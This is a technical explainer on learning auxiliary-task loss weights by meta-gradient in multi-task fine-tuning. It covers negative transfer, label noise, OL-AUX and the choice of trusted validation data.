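# Learning Auxiliary-Task Loss Weights by Meta-Gradient in Multi-Task Fine-Tuning

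## Auxiliary tasks, loss weights and harmful data

Multi-task fine-tuning means training an existing model further on several datasets together. Often only one of them, a small one, represents the task the model will be used for. Practitioners add the others in the hope that what the model learns from them will carry over to that task. Some of the added datasets help, some make no difference, and some make the model worse at it. Practitioners usually control this by giving each dataset a weight, which sets how much its errors count in training, but good weights are hard to choose. Meta-gradient methods choose them during training. They compute how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on a reserved set of correctly labelled examples, then move the weight in the direction that lowers that error.

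### Losses, gradients and task weights

A neural network computes its output from its input and its parameters, a large collection of adjustable numbers denoted together by $\theta$. Pre-training sets the parameters using a broad corpus. Fine-tuning starts from those values and continues training on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose.

A loss is a number for how badly the model predicts on some data. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, lists the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. A gradient step moves all the parameters a short way against that slope:

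$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Training repeats such steps many times, each on a small random batch of examples.

The end task is the only task whose performance on new data matters. An auxiliary task is a dataset with its own loss that the model trains on only because it may help the end task. In a typical pair, from *Should We Be Pre-Training?* (Dery, Michel and colleagues, 2021), the end task was to sort the citations in scientific papers into six classes by purpose, with 1,688 labelled examples. The auxiliary task was to fill in masked words in computer-science papers, which needs no human labels, so almost any amount of training data is available. Worse word prediction was acceptable if the citation classifier improved.

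Both tasks shared a body, the 2019 language model RoBERTa, and each had its own head, a small output layer on top. The auxiliary task could therefore affect the citation classifier only through the body. A large language model that answers every task in text needs no separate heads, so its tasks share every trainable parameter.

With $n$ auxiliary tasks, training minimises a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta, w) = w_0 L_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i(\theta)$$

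Here $L_0$ is the end task's training loss, $L_i$ is the loss of auxiliary task $i$, and the task weights $w_0, \dots, w_n$ are zero or positive. Uniform weighting gives every task the same fixed weight. Papers differ in how they scale the weights. Dery and colleagues make them sum to one, while *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (Goldfeder, So and Lipson, 2025) describes the standard loss as one that keeps the end task's weight at 1.

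The convention matters more than it looks, because multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect on a plain gradient step as multiplying the learning rate. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, worked out the consequence for a simple linear network with one auxiliary task, equally noisy labels on both tasks and an endless stream of fresh examples. They fixed the end task's weight at 1 and gave the auxiliary task weight $\beta$. For a small learning rate, the end-task error settles at

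$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0 \left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{1+\beta}\right)$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the error without the auxiliary task and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two tasks. The best $\beta$ is $\sqrt{2}-1$, about 0.41, however closely the tasks correlate, and at $\beta = 1$ the whole benefit has gone. Even an auxiliary task identical to the end task can have too much weight: a larger $\beta$ averages out label noise up to a point, but it also lengthens the effective step, which adds noise back. So a task weight is not simply a rating of how relevant the task is.

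### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when training on an auxiliary task worsens end-task performance. Dery and colleagues probably encountered it in a biomedical experiment. The end task was to classify relations between chemicals and proteins, with 4,169 labelled examples, and the auxiliary task was masked-word prediction on biomedical papers. The classifier trained on both tasks with uniform weighting scored 80.26 on F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 100, while RoBERTa fine-tuned on the end task alone scored 82.10. The same method had raised a citation classifier's score from 66.03 to 69.27. The biomedical drop of nearly two points is only suggestive, because the 80.26 is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 3.79.

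Evidence from current language models is firmer. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, generated eight types of question from one set of neuroscience papers and fine-tuned models on different mixtures, always with 6,000 examples. On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average task type with critiques of a study's methods lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require several facts at once, by 9.7 percentage points. Training on equal parts of all seven other types barely improved multi-hop accuracy over the untuned model (22% against 20%), while a mixture that left out the critiques and two other types reached 34%. Training on definitions helped with multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions slightly hurt performance on definitions, so a symmetric measure of task similarity cannot determine which task to add.

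*ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classifies the harm an auxiliary task does by whether a better loss weight can remove it. It defines the transfer gain at auxiliary weight $\lambda$ as end-task performance with the auxiliary task minus performance without it. Negative transfer is weak if the gain is negative at the weight in use, and strong if the gain is negative at every positive weight, in which case the only remedy is to drop the task. In the paper's image-recognition experiments, classifying paintings caused weak negative transfer and classifying quick sketches caused strong negative transfer.

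Why extra data should help at all is easiest to see in linear regression, where Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning*, derived exact conditions. Auxiliary data reduce variance, the part of the error that comes from having a small sample, and add bias, because the auxiliary task has a somewhat different right answer. For a single auxiliary task with weight $\lambda$, and the end task's weight at 1, their condition for a benefit becomes

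$$\lambda\left[(\sigma_a^2 - \sigma_0^2)\,v + B\right] < 2\sigma_0^2\, v, \qquad v = \frac{d}{N-d-1}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the label-noise variances of the auxiliary and end tasks, $B$ is the squared distance between the two right answers, $d$ is the number of input features and $N$ the number of examples. Suppose $v = 0.1$ and both noise variances are 1. With $B = 0.1$ the auxiliary task helps at any weight below 2, and with $B = 1$ only below 0.2. If $B$ stays at 0.1 but the auxiliary noise variance rises to 5, the limit is 0.4.

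In this model, a small enough weight always helps, because the variance falls in proportion to $\lambda$ while the bias grows only with $\lambda^2$, so strong negative transfer cannot occur. But Jiang and colleagues found it in deep networks, where the tasks do not share their inputs as they do in the regression. The formula is therefore useful for identifying which quantities matter, but unreliable for deciding whether a given dataset deserves any weight.

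### Three causes

Two tasks may require different values of the same parameters. In *DPI*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) call the result a seesaw effect, in which one task declines as another improves. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance* (2026) offers some evidence on the mechanism. In its experiments on older open models such as Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning on one task generally lowered performance on another, and the drop was larger where the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components. Freezing the shared components reversed part of the drop.

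Opposing gradients are weak evidence that an auxiliary task harms the end task. Jiang and colleagues found little correlation between transfer gain and the angle between the two tasks' gradients. They give the example of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which can oppose the end task's training gradient yet improve results on new data by limiting overfitting.

Under a fixed training budget, every added dataset, relevant or not, displaces examples of the others. Siboni and Rostami's budget of 6,000 examples, for instance, gives each of seven task types about 857. Grégoire, Chaudhary and Verboven (2023) point out in *Sample-Level Weighting for Multi-Task Learning with Auxiliary Tasks* that an irrelevant task can also set most of the direction of an update if its gradient is much larger than the end task's. Irrelevance alone does not necessarily hurt performance. In the linear network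 of Milanesio and colleagues, an uncorrelated auxiliary task leaves the end-task error unchanged at any auxiliary weight, but the end task there keeps its full weight and never runs short of data.

Even an entirely relevant auxiliary task can teach the model the wrong thing if its labels are incorrect. The damage depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number.

### Kinds of label noise

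In uniform (or symmetric) noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which each wrong class receives a share $\eta/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes and noise rate $\eta$. With ten classes and 40% noise, 60% of the examples of a class keep their correct label and each wrong label gets about 4.4%. The correct label is still by far the most common, so the errors partly cancel over many examples.

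Errors cancel less well when they all fall into one class. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes how this happens when annotators overlook objects and leave them in a "background" class. At 40% noise, 60% of the labels are then correct and 40% share the same wrong class. Past 50%, the wrong label is in the majority. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, uniform label flips at a 40% rate cut one network's accuracy from 95.5% to 67.97%. Flips into a single class cut another network's accuracy from 92.5% to 59.54%. Because the networks differed, the two drops can't be used to rank the two kinds of noise.

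The extreme case is a task whose labels are consistently wrong, for instance because someone swapped two columns or applied the wrong rule. More data then makes matters worse, because the model learns the wrong rule more firmly. In the regression condition above, random errors raise $\sigma_a^2$, whose effect shrinks as the sample grows, but a consistent error shifts the auxiliary task's optimal solution and so enters $B$, which more data does not reduce.

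Labelling errors in real datasets are often consistent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 labelled document images and found frequent errors that ran in the same direction in the training, validation and test portions, because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. Models trained on the collection learned the mistaken convention and applied it with high confidence. Careful academic datasets also contain errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the examples it checked in two datasets for translating English into formal logic.

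Bad labels can also cause harm outside their own subject. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to school mathematics problems and then asked it unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong solutions to over 60% after training on the most absurd ones, with little loss of general capability. In earlier experiments on GPT-4o, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that such effects depend on the fraction of incorrect data in the mixture, which task weights can change. In those experiments, however, subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, so the danger cannot be judged reliably by how bad the labels look.

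### Why trying every combination fails

The obvious way to set the weights is to try several combinations and keep the best. With 5 candidate values for each of 10 tasks, there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations, and each needs its own fine-tuning run. At an hour per run, a single machine would take about 1,100 years. Even if the only choice is which tasks to include, seven tasks give 127 possible mixtures.

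However, the size of the grid is less of a problem than it seems, because not every combination has to be run. Siboni and Rostami fitted a model in which each task type adds or subtracts a fixed amount of end-task accuracy. On Qwen3-32B, fitting it to 24 randomly drawn runs recovered 96% of the predictive gain from the full set. When effects are roughly additive, a few dozen runs can be enough to find a decent fixed mixture.

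Such a search finds only weights that stay fixed throughout training. Grégoire and colleagues note that an auxiliary task can help the shared body form a useful representation early on and interfere with finer adjustments later. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) studied mostly tasks of this sort. Letting each weight in the ten-task example change once, halfway through training, would expand the grid to $5^{20}$ combinations, about 95 trillion.

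### The bilevel problem

Choosing the weights is an optimisation with another optimisation inside it, a bilevel problem:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*(w)), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{total}}(\theta, w)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the parameters that minimise the weighted training loss for given weights $w$. The left-hand part picks the weights whose trained model has the lowest loss $L_{\text{val}}$ on end-task validation data. Dery and colleagues use this formulation to weight whole tasks, with an optional final round of fine-tuning on the end task, and Ren and colleagues use it to weight individual training examples.

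The validation data stand in for the new end-task examples that the model will be used on. The end task's training loss cannot replace the validation loss, because no mixture lowers it further than training on the end task alone. An auxiliary task would therefore never get any weight, however much it reduced overfitting. The validation examples need correct labels, or the method will give more weight to tasks that reproduce the mistakes, which is why the set is called a trusted validation set. The examples must also be separate from the test set, because weights fitted to a sample make results on that sample look too good. Because the validation data represent only the end task, a validation loss on citation labels would not reflect the misalignment that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured on unrelated questions.

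Solving the problem exactly would require training a model to completion for every set of weights considered, which would bring back the compute demands of the search. The exact solution would also be a single fixed $w$. Meta-gradient methods instead update the weights alongside the parameters, using the derivative of the validation loss through one or a few training steps.

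## Computing how a task's weight changes the end-task loss

Computing the derivative for a single training step requires only elementary calculus. Lin, Baweja and colleagues (2019) derived it for the end task's training loss in *Adaptive Auxiliary Task Weighting for Reinforcement Learning*. Dery and colleagues later gave a similar argument for a held-out validation loss and let the end task's own weight $w_0$ change along with the others. The derivation below follows Dery and colleagues.

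### The one-step derivation

A gradient step on the weighted loss takes the current parameters $\theta_t$ to

$$\theta_{t+1}(w) = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{n} w_i \nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

On the right-hand side, only the weights can still vary, and they enter linearly. A slightly larger $w_i$ moves the updated parameters slightly further along $-\nabla L_i$.

Close to $\theta_t$ the validation loss behaves almost like a flat slope, so its change is roughly its gradient multiplied by the displacement. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

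$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}(w)) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{n} w_i\, \nabla L_i(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)$$

The weight $w_i$ appears in just one term of the sum, and differentiating by it leaves the meta-gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}(w))}{\partial w_i} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_i(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)$$

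The symbol $\top$ marks an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The sum is the task's alignment score, $a_i$. The weight moves against the derivative with its own step size, $\eta_w$, so the update is $w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta_w \eta\, a_i$.

A positive score means the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart. A small step down the auxiliary gradient then lowers the validation loss too, so the weight rises. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the same step raises the validation loss and the weight falls. The score also depends on the gradients' lengths. An auxiliary gradient of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 to the validation gradient scores as much as one of length 1 that points exactly the same way as the validation gradient. Multiplying an auxiliary loss by ten therefore makes its weight change ten times as fast.

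In a model with separate heads, an auxiliary task's score comes entirely from the shared body, because the auxiliary loss and the validation loss use different heads. The end task's training loss uses the same head as the validation loss, so the score for $w_0$ also includes terms from that head.

The rule for gaining weight is stricter if the weights must sum to one. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, analysed this case for single training examples, dividing each weight by the total $S$. To first order, the derivative becomes

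$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w_i} \approx -\frac{\eta}{S}\left(a_i - \sum_k p_k a_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{w_k}{S}$$

A task now gains weight only if its score is above the current weighted average. A helpful task can therefore lose weight if the others help more, and a harmful one can gain weight if the others are worse.

### What the approximation leaves out

The chain rule also gives the exact derivative for one step, which Du and colleagues use:

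$$-\eta\, \nabla L_i(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1})$$

It differs from the approximation only in evaluating the validation gradient after the step instead of before it. Neither form needs second derivatives, because the weights enter the step linearly.

What the expansion discards is mostly contained in its next term,

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j\, \nabla L_i^\top H\, \nabla L_j$$

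where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. This term accounts for curvature: a slope that points downhill at the start of a step may flatten out or turn upwards before the end. It also contains a product for every pair of tasks. Two tasks that both push down the same steep direction may overshoot together although either would be safe alone, and the first-order score misses this because it rates each task as if the others made no difference.

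*NoiseRater* (Zhao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the same derivation to choose the random noise on which an image generator trains. It shows that the error in the predicted change in loss is of order $\eta^2$, provided the validation gradient changes at a limited rate. Halving the learning rate $\eta$ therefore cuts the error to about a quarter but only halves the predicted change.

For a language model, the approximation's error over a single plain gradient step can be small. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, derived the same inner product while dividing credit for a model's performance among its training examples. They tested the approximation on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They drew 20 subsets of each batch, computed the plain gradient step for each subset, and compared the resulting change in validation loss with the prediction.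 After they trimmed outliers, the average error was generally under 5% at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and under 10% at $10^{-4}$. With the second-order term included, it was under 2% and 4%, respectively. The error looks worse at the lower rate because the change in loss is so small that numerical inaccuracy inflates the percentage.

The optimiser causes a larger discrepancy. Most models train with Adam, which keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves each parameter by $\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. With $v$ held fixed, a task's effect on the next step is proportional to

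$$\sum_k \frac{(\nabla L_i)_k\, (\nabla L_{\text{val}})_k}{\sqrt{v_k}+\epsilon}$$

where $k$ runs over the parameters. This sum can even have the opposite sign to the plain inner product. Take a model with two parameters, a validation gradient of $(3, 1)$ and an auxiliary gradient of $(1, -2)$. The plain score is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the task appears helpful. If $\sqrt{v}$ is $(3, 0.5)$, the Adam version is $1 - 4 = -3$, and the task is harmful. The running average also delays the effect. At Adam's usual setting, only a tenth of the current gradient enters the current step, and the rest arrives over later steps.

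*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. In a model trained with Adam, the plain inner product had a correlation of 0.84 with the true one-step effects of individual training examples, while a score based on Adam's own update reached 0.999. At 0.84 the plain score would still sort most examples correctly. The figure may not hold for whole tasks, though, because summing over a task's examples averages out random errors but leaves any systematic distortion in place.

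### A worked example

Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem that has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$:

$$L_0 = x^2 + y^2, \qquad L_1 = (x-0.5)^2 + (y-0.5)^2, \qquad L_2 = -L_0$$

The end-task loss $L_0$ is lowest at the origin. The first auxiliary loss, $L_1$, pulls towards the point $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the second, $L_2$, pushes away from the origin everywhere. There are no separate validation data, so $L_0$ also serves as $L_{\text{val}}$. The weight on $L_0$ stays at 1.

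Suppose training starts at $(1, 1)$ with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight step of 0.5 and both auxiliary weights at 1. The gradient of $L_0$ there is $(2, 2)$.

| Task | Gradient at (1, 1) | Alignment score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | (1, 1) | 2·1 + 2·1 = 4 | 1 + 0.5·0.1·4 = 1.2 |
| $L_2$ | (−2, −2) | 2·(−2) + 2·(−2) = −8 | 1 − 0.5·0.1·8 = 0.6 |

The three gradients add up to $(1, 1)$, so the parameters move to $(0.9, 0.9)$ and $L_0$ falls from 2 to 1.62. The first-order expansion gives 1.60, and the 0.02 difference is the curvature term. The exact derivative uses the gradient of $L_0$ after the step, $(1.8, 1.8)$, so $L_1$ gets a score of 3.6 instead of 4.

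If training continues with these settings, the weight of $L_1$ peaks at about 1.43 after four updates and then declines. The weight of $L_2$ drops below zero at the fourth update. Lin and colleagues' algorithm sets no lower limit on the weights, and a negative weight does no harm in this problem because subtracting $L_2$ is the same as adding $L_0$.

Fixed weights do worse. With both weights at 1, $L_2$ cancels $L_0$, leaving only $L_1$, and training ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the end-task loss is 0.5. Removing $L_2$ by hand helps only partly, because $L_0 + L_1$ is lowest at $(0.25, 0.25)$. There the gradient of $L_0$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the gradient of $L_1$ is $(-0.5, -0.5)$, and their inner product is $-0.5$. $L_1$ helped at $(1, 1)$ but is now harmful, and training cannot settle at the origin with any positive fixed weight on it. In Lin and colleagues' own runs from four starting points,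 their method reached the origin every time. The weight of $L_1$ rose and then fell, while the weight of $L_2$ dropped quickly.

However, this example is an easy case for the method. From $(1, 1)$, all three gradients lie along one line, so extra weight on $L_1$ does nothing that a higher learning rate on $L_0$ couldn't do. In fine-tuning, an auxiliary task is useful if it contributes something that the end task's few examples lack. A real harmful task is also unlikely to oppose the end task at every point, so it is harder to detect than $L_2$.

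### OL-AUX: adding up scores over several steps

Lin and colleagues developed the update into an algorithm called OL-AUX, short for Online Learning for Auxiliary losses. Their setting was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error and the end-task gradient is very noisy. Because a single step says little about long-term progress, they judged the weights over a horizon of $N$ steps. Expanding every step to first order and adding up the changes gives

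$$L_0(\theta_{t+N}) - L_0(\theta_t) \approx -\eta \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \nabla L_0(\theta_{t+j})^\top \nabla L_{\text{total}}(\theta_{t+j})$$

For the derivative by one weight, OL-AUX then uses

$$-\eta \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \nabla L_0(\theta_{t+j})^\top \nabla L_i(\theta_{t+j})$$

This leaves out the effect of a weight on later gradients. Changing $w_i$ moves $\theta_{t+1}$, so every gradient after the first step comes from a different point. The full derivative, for weights that stay constant over the $N$ steps, is

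$$-\eta\, \nabla L_0(\theta_{t+N})^\top \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \left[\prod_{k=j+1}^{N-1} \left(I - \eta H_{t+k}\right)\right] \nabla L_i(\theta_{t+j})$$

where $H_{t+k}$ is now the Hessian of the weighted training loss, $I$ is the identity matrix, and later steps stand to the left in the product. OL-AUX drops the product and evaluates the end-task gradient at each intermediate point instead of at the end. In the two-parameter example, with both weights at 1 and $N = 2$, it gives $-0.688$ for $L_1$ where the exact value is $-0.525$. The sign is right, but the size is about 31% too large.

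So the $N$-step derivative is the sum of $N$ one-step derivatives. It smooths out noise between batches, but it cannot credit a task for changes to the shared body that help only later. Accounting for these delayed effects requires differentiating through the whole sequence of steps or, for training that has converged, using implicit differentiation.

The complete algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set all auxiliary weights to 1 and keep the end task's weight at 1 throughout.
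2. Collect new data with the current model, draw a batch, and take a training step on $\log L_0 + \sum_i w_i \log L_i$.
3. For each auxiliary task, record the inner product of $\nabla \log L_0$ and $\nabla \log L_i$ at the parameters before the step.
4. After every $N$ steps, add up each task's recorded products, multiply the sum by $\eta$ and the weight step, and add the result to the task's weight.

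The logarithms remove the effect of each loss's units. Since $\nabla \log L = \nabla L / L$, multiplying a loss by ten doesn't change the gradient of its logarithm. But dividing by $L$ also scales the gradient up more as the loss approaches zero, so an auxiliary task that the model has almost mastered can keep a strong influence on training.

OL-AUX scores the tasks on the end task's training loss, using the same batches that train the model, rather than on held-out data. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where the system keeps collecting new experience, but in fine-tuning on fixed examples the scores don't reflect whether a task reduces overfitting. Training-loss scores would also be useless for adjusting the end task's weight, $w_0$, because the inner product of a gradient with itself is never negative, so $w_0$ could never fall. With Dery and colleagues' held-out loss, $w_0$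 can fall when the model starts to overfit or when some of the end task's training labels are wrong.

### Experiments with OL-AUX

Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on three Atari games (Breakout, Pong and Seaquest) and three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a point in space, bringing the five fingers of a hand to target positions, and turning an object with one finger. In the robot tasks, the surroundings and the goal were shown only as images with depth information.

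Five auxiliary tasks, none of which needs human labels, helped to train the network that processes the images. Baweja (2019), in *Leveraging learning techniques for agricultural robotics*, a thesis by one of the algorithm's developers, describes them in detail for the robot experiments. The network had to

- predict its own encoding of the next image from the current image and the action;
- work out which action led from one image to the next;
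- estimate by what angle, up to 30 degrees either way, an image had been rotated;
- reconstruct the image from its encoding;
- predict how strongly each part of the picture was moving.

All runs used $N = 5$ and five random seeds. The baselines were training without auxiliary tasks, uniform weighting with the same logarithms, and the rule from *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, which uses an auxiliary gradient only when its cosine with the end-task gradient is not negative. Uniform weighting outperformed training without auxiliary tasks in every environment. OL-AUX improved on uniform weighting and, according to Lin and colleagues, needed fewer than half the samples to converge. Baweja reports a reduction in samples of about threefold for the hand and finger and twofold for the arm.

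On the robot tasks, OL-AUX also did at least as well as the best single auxiliary task, which differed by environment. Inferring the action was the most useful task for the hand, where it kept a large weight, but it helped little with the finger. A task's weight did not always match how useful it was on its own. Predicting motion did little for the finger by itself, yet it briefly had the largest weight. For the hand, it worked well alone but received a fairly low weight. This mismatch could be a sensible response to overlap between tasks or an error in the scores, and the experiments do not show which. Lin and colleagues compared OL-AUX with a grid search over fixed weights only on the hand task, so most of the evidence compares it with untuned alternatives.

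The OL-AUX paper attributes part of the method's success to its longer horizon. OL-AUX with $N = 5$ clearly beat both a version with $N = 1$ and a version that updated the weights every five steps from a one-step score computed on five times as much data. But the comparison probably confuses the effect of the horizon with the effect of how fast the weights change. The published formula adds five scores without dividing by five, while the $N = 1$ version used a weight step one-fifth as large, so over five training steps its weights would have moved only about a fifth as far for the same scores. The other version applied a single score at the full weight step, so its weights would also have moved about a fifth as far, assuming that its losses were averages over the data. If the code followed the formula, faster adaptation could explain much of the advantage of $N = 5$.

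A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the work, likewise called it an overreach to credit "long-term reasoning", arguing that five steps should not be enough to tell good auxiliary tasks from bad ones. The reviewer also noted that the derivation does not hold for Adam, which all the experiments used. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this in the final paper and write that it was not a big issue in practice.

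Results from supervised learning, which is closer to fine-tuning, are less favourable. *HydaLearn* (Verboven, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2020) compared OL-AUX with its own method on two prediction problems: deaths in hospital, with length of stay as the auxiliary task, and mortgage defaults, with early repayment as the auxiliary task. Every method had the same tuning budget. The scores are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with standard deviations in brackets.

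| Method | Hospital deaths | Mortgage defaults |
|---|---|---|
| End task only | 0.819 (0.004) | 0.732 (0.010) |
| Fixed weights | 0.834 (0.007) | 0.745 (0.019) |
| Cosine rule | 0.774 (0.018) | 0.738 (0.011) |
| OL-AUX | 0.833 (0.005) | 0.743 (0.015) |
| HydaLearn | 0.839 (0.003) | 0.760 (0.009) |

OL-AUX did better than ignoring the auxiliary task but no better than a tuned fixed weight. These experiments used plain gradient steps, so Adam cannot be the reason. Verboven and colleagues argue that a task's usefulness varies sharply from batch to batch, whereas OL-AUX adjusts the weights only gradually and after the batch has changed the model. HydaLearn instead takes a trial step on each task's loss, measures how each step changes end-task performance, and uses the results to set the weights for that same batch.

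Verboven and colleagues' test of a harmful task is more worrying. They gave the auxiliary task random labels, on a training set of 1,000 examples, and OL-AUX kept increasing its weight throughout training, which they call "most surprising". This is a single artificial experiment by the developers of a competing method, but a task with meaningless labels is a more realistic threat than $L_2$.

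## Choosing the validation data that judge the tasks

The validation gradient enters every alignment score, so an unsuitable trusted validation set distorts all the task weights. Choosing the set therefore comes before any decision about update rules or step sizes. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz et al., 2025) says that the effects of the set's quality and bias are still not fully understood. Practitioners have to rely on a few experiments and elementary statistics.

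### Matching the data the model will meet

The validation loss is an average over examples, so each task's score is an average too. If a share $\pi_g$ of the validation examples belongs to kind $g$, then

$$a_i = \sum_g \pi_g\, a_{i,g}$$

where $a_{i,g}$ is the score of task $i$ on that kind alone. Suppose 90% of the validation questions are short and 10% are long, and an auxiliary task scores $+1$ on the short ones and $-5$ on the long ones. Its overall score is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, so its weight rises. If users actually send long questions half the time, the correct score is $-2$.

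The learned weights need not match the proportions in the validation set. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) trained GPT-2 on Chinese and English instructions and used a validation set that was 60% Chinese and 40% English. The method with the lowest validation and test losses did not produce the weights closest to 60:40.

A partial mismatch between validation and test data seems tolerable. In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) used alignment scores to select problems for the reinforcement learning of language models, rather than to weight tasks. They took validation problems from the 2022 AMC, an American school mathematics competition, and tested on the 2023 AMC and the harder AIME. Selecting problems by alignment rather than at random raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.2% on the AMC and from 17.2% to 18.3% on the AIME. When the researchers replaced half of the training rewards with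 coin flips, the gains were larger on both tests (58.5% to 68.2% and 15.8% to 20.5%). They warn that a larger mismatch, such as validating on general-knowledge questions and testing on the AIME, would select the wrong problems, but they did not test this.

Combining validation data for two target tasks can improve performance on one much more than on the other. Using a combined set from two science benchmarks, Yang and colleagues raised accuracy from 55.2% to 59.3% on TheoremQA, but only from 35.5% to 35.7% on SuperGPQA.

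### Splitting off or labelling anew

The easiest source of validation data is the end task's own training data. Holding some of it out leaves fewer examples to train on, which matters for an end task as small as citation classification. The held-out sample has to come from the end task alone. *BLISS* (2025) held out 10% of a whole training corpus to set weights for its domains, which is reasonable in general pre-training. In multi-task fine-tuning, however, such a sample would also measure performance on the auxiliary tasks.

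A validation split has the same problems as the data it comes from. If the same mistakes appear in every split, as in the audited document-image collection, weights that favour those mistakes will also raise the test score. Labelling new examples is worth the expense if the old labels may be consistently wrong, or if the inputs have changed since the original data was collected.

Real examples are also a natural choice of validation data for weighting synthetic ones. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used real conversations this way. Adding the synthetic data without weights sometimes hurt performance, but the weighted versions beat the unweighted ones in all three test environments.

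### How many examples

An alignment score is estimated from a sample of validation examples. If the inner products of a task's gradient with the gradients of single validation examples have mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, the score from $m$ examples has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$. With $a = 1$ and $s = 5$, the standard error is 0.5 for 100 examples but about 1.3 for 15, which leaves the sign of the score uncertain. Randomness from the training batches averages out over thousands of steps, but this error persists as long as the validation examples stay the same.

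Surprisingly few examples can be enough. Ren and colleagues varied the number of clean images on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels to one class. Using only 15 clean images for all ten classes lowered accuracy by about 2%, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network on the same clean images did much worse with 15 images but caught up at around 1,000. Simply training on the clean data is therefore worth testing when that many labels are available.

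This is an image result from 2018, with a weight for every training example. The newer evidence from language models is roughly compatible with it:

- *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) searched for biased judgements in preference data by estimating how each training example affects the validation loss. Detection stopped improving at about 50 validation examples for a bias towards long answers and at about 100 for a bias towards flattery.
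- Yang and colleagues picked training problems for an arithmetic puzzle, Countdown, from a pool in which only 12% of the problems were of that kind. Test accuracy was 32.7% with 10 validation problems, 32.1% with 30 and 34.0% with 100, against 10.4% for random selection. The puzzles are unlike the rest of the pool, so a rough gradient was probably enough to find them.
- *Optimsyn* (2026) guided the generation of medical training data for a model with 8 billion parameters. Results improved steadily from 100 to 800 randomly drawn validation examples and barely after that. But 100 examples chosen to cover the range of skills came close to the full set of 1,273.

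None of these experiments weighted whole tasks. Averaging over a task's many training examples makes its gradient less noisy, but it doesn't reduce the noise from the validation data. The medical result suggests that a varied end task needs either several hundred validation examples or about a hundred carefully selected ones.

### Overfitting to the validation set

The learned weights can also overfit the validation set. *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in terms of how much the trained model and the learned weights would change if a single validation example were replaced. The less they change, the smaller the expected gap between validation loss and loss on new data. The resulting bounds on this gap shrink roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of validation examples, and grow with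 the number of weight updates and the number of training steps between them. The bounds are too loose to predict the actual gap for deep networks.

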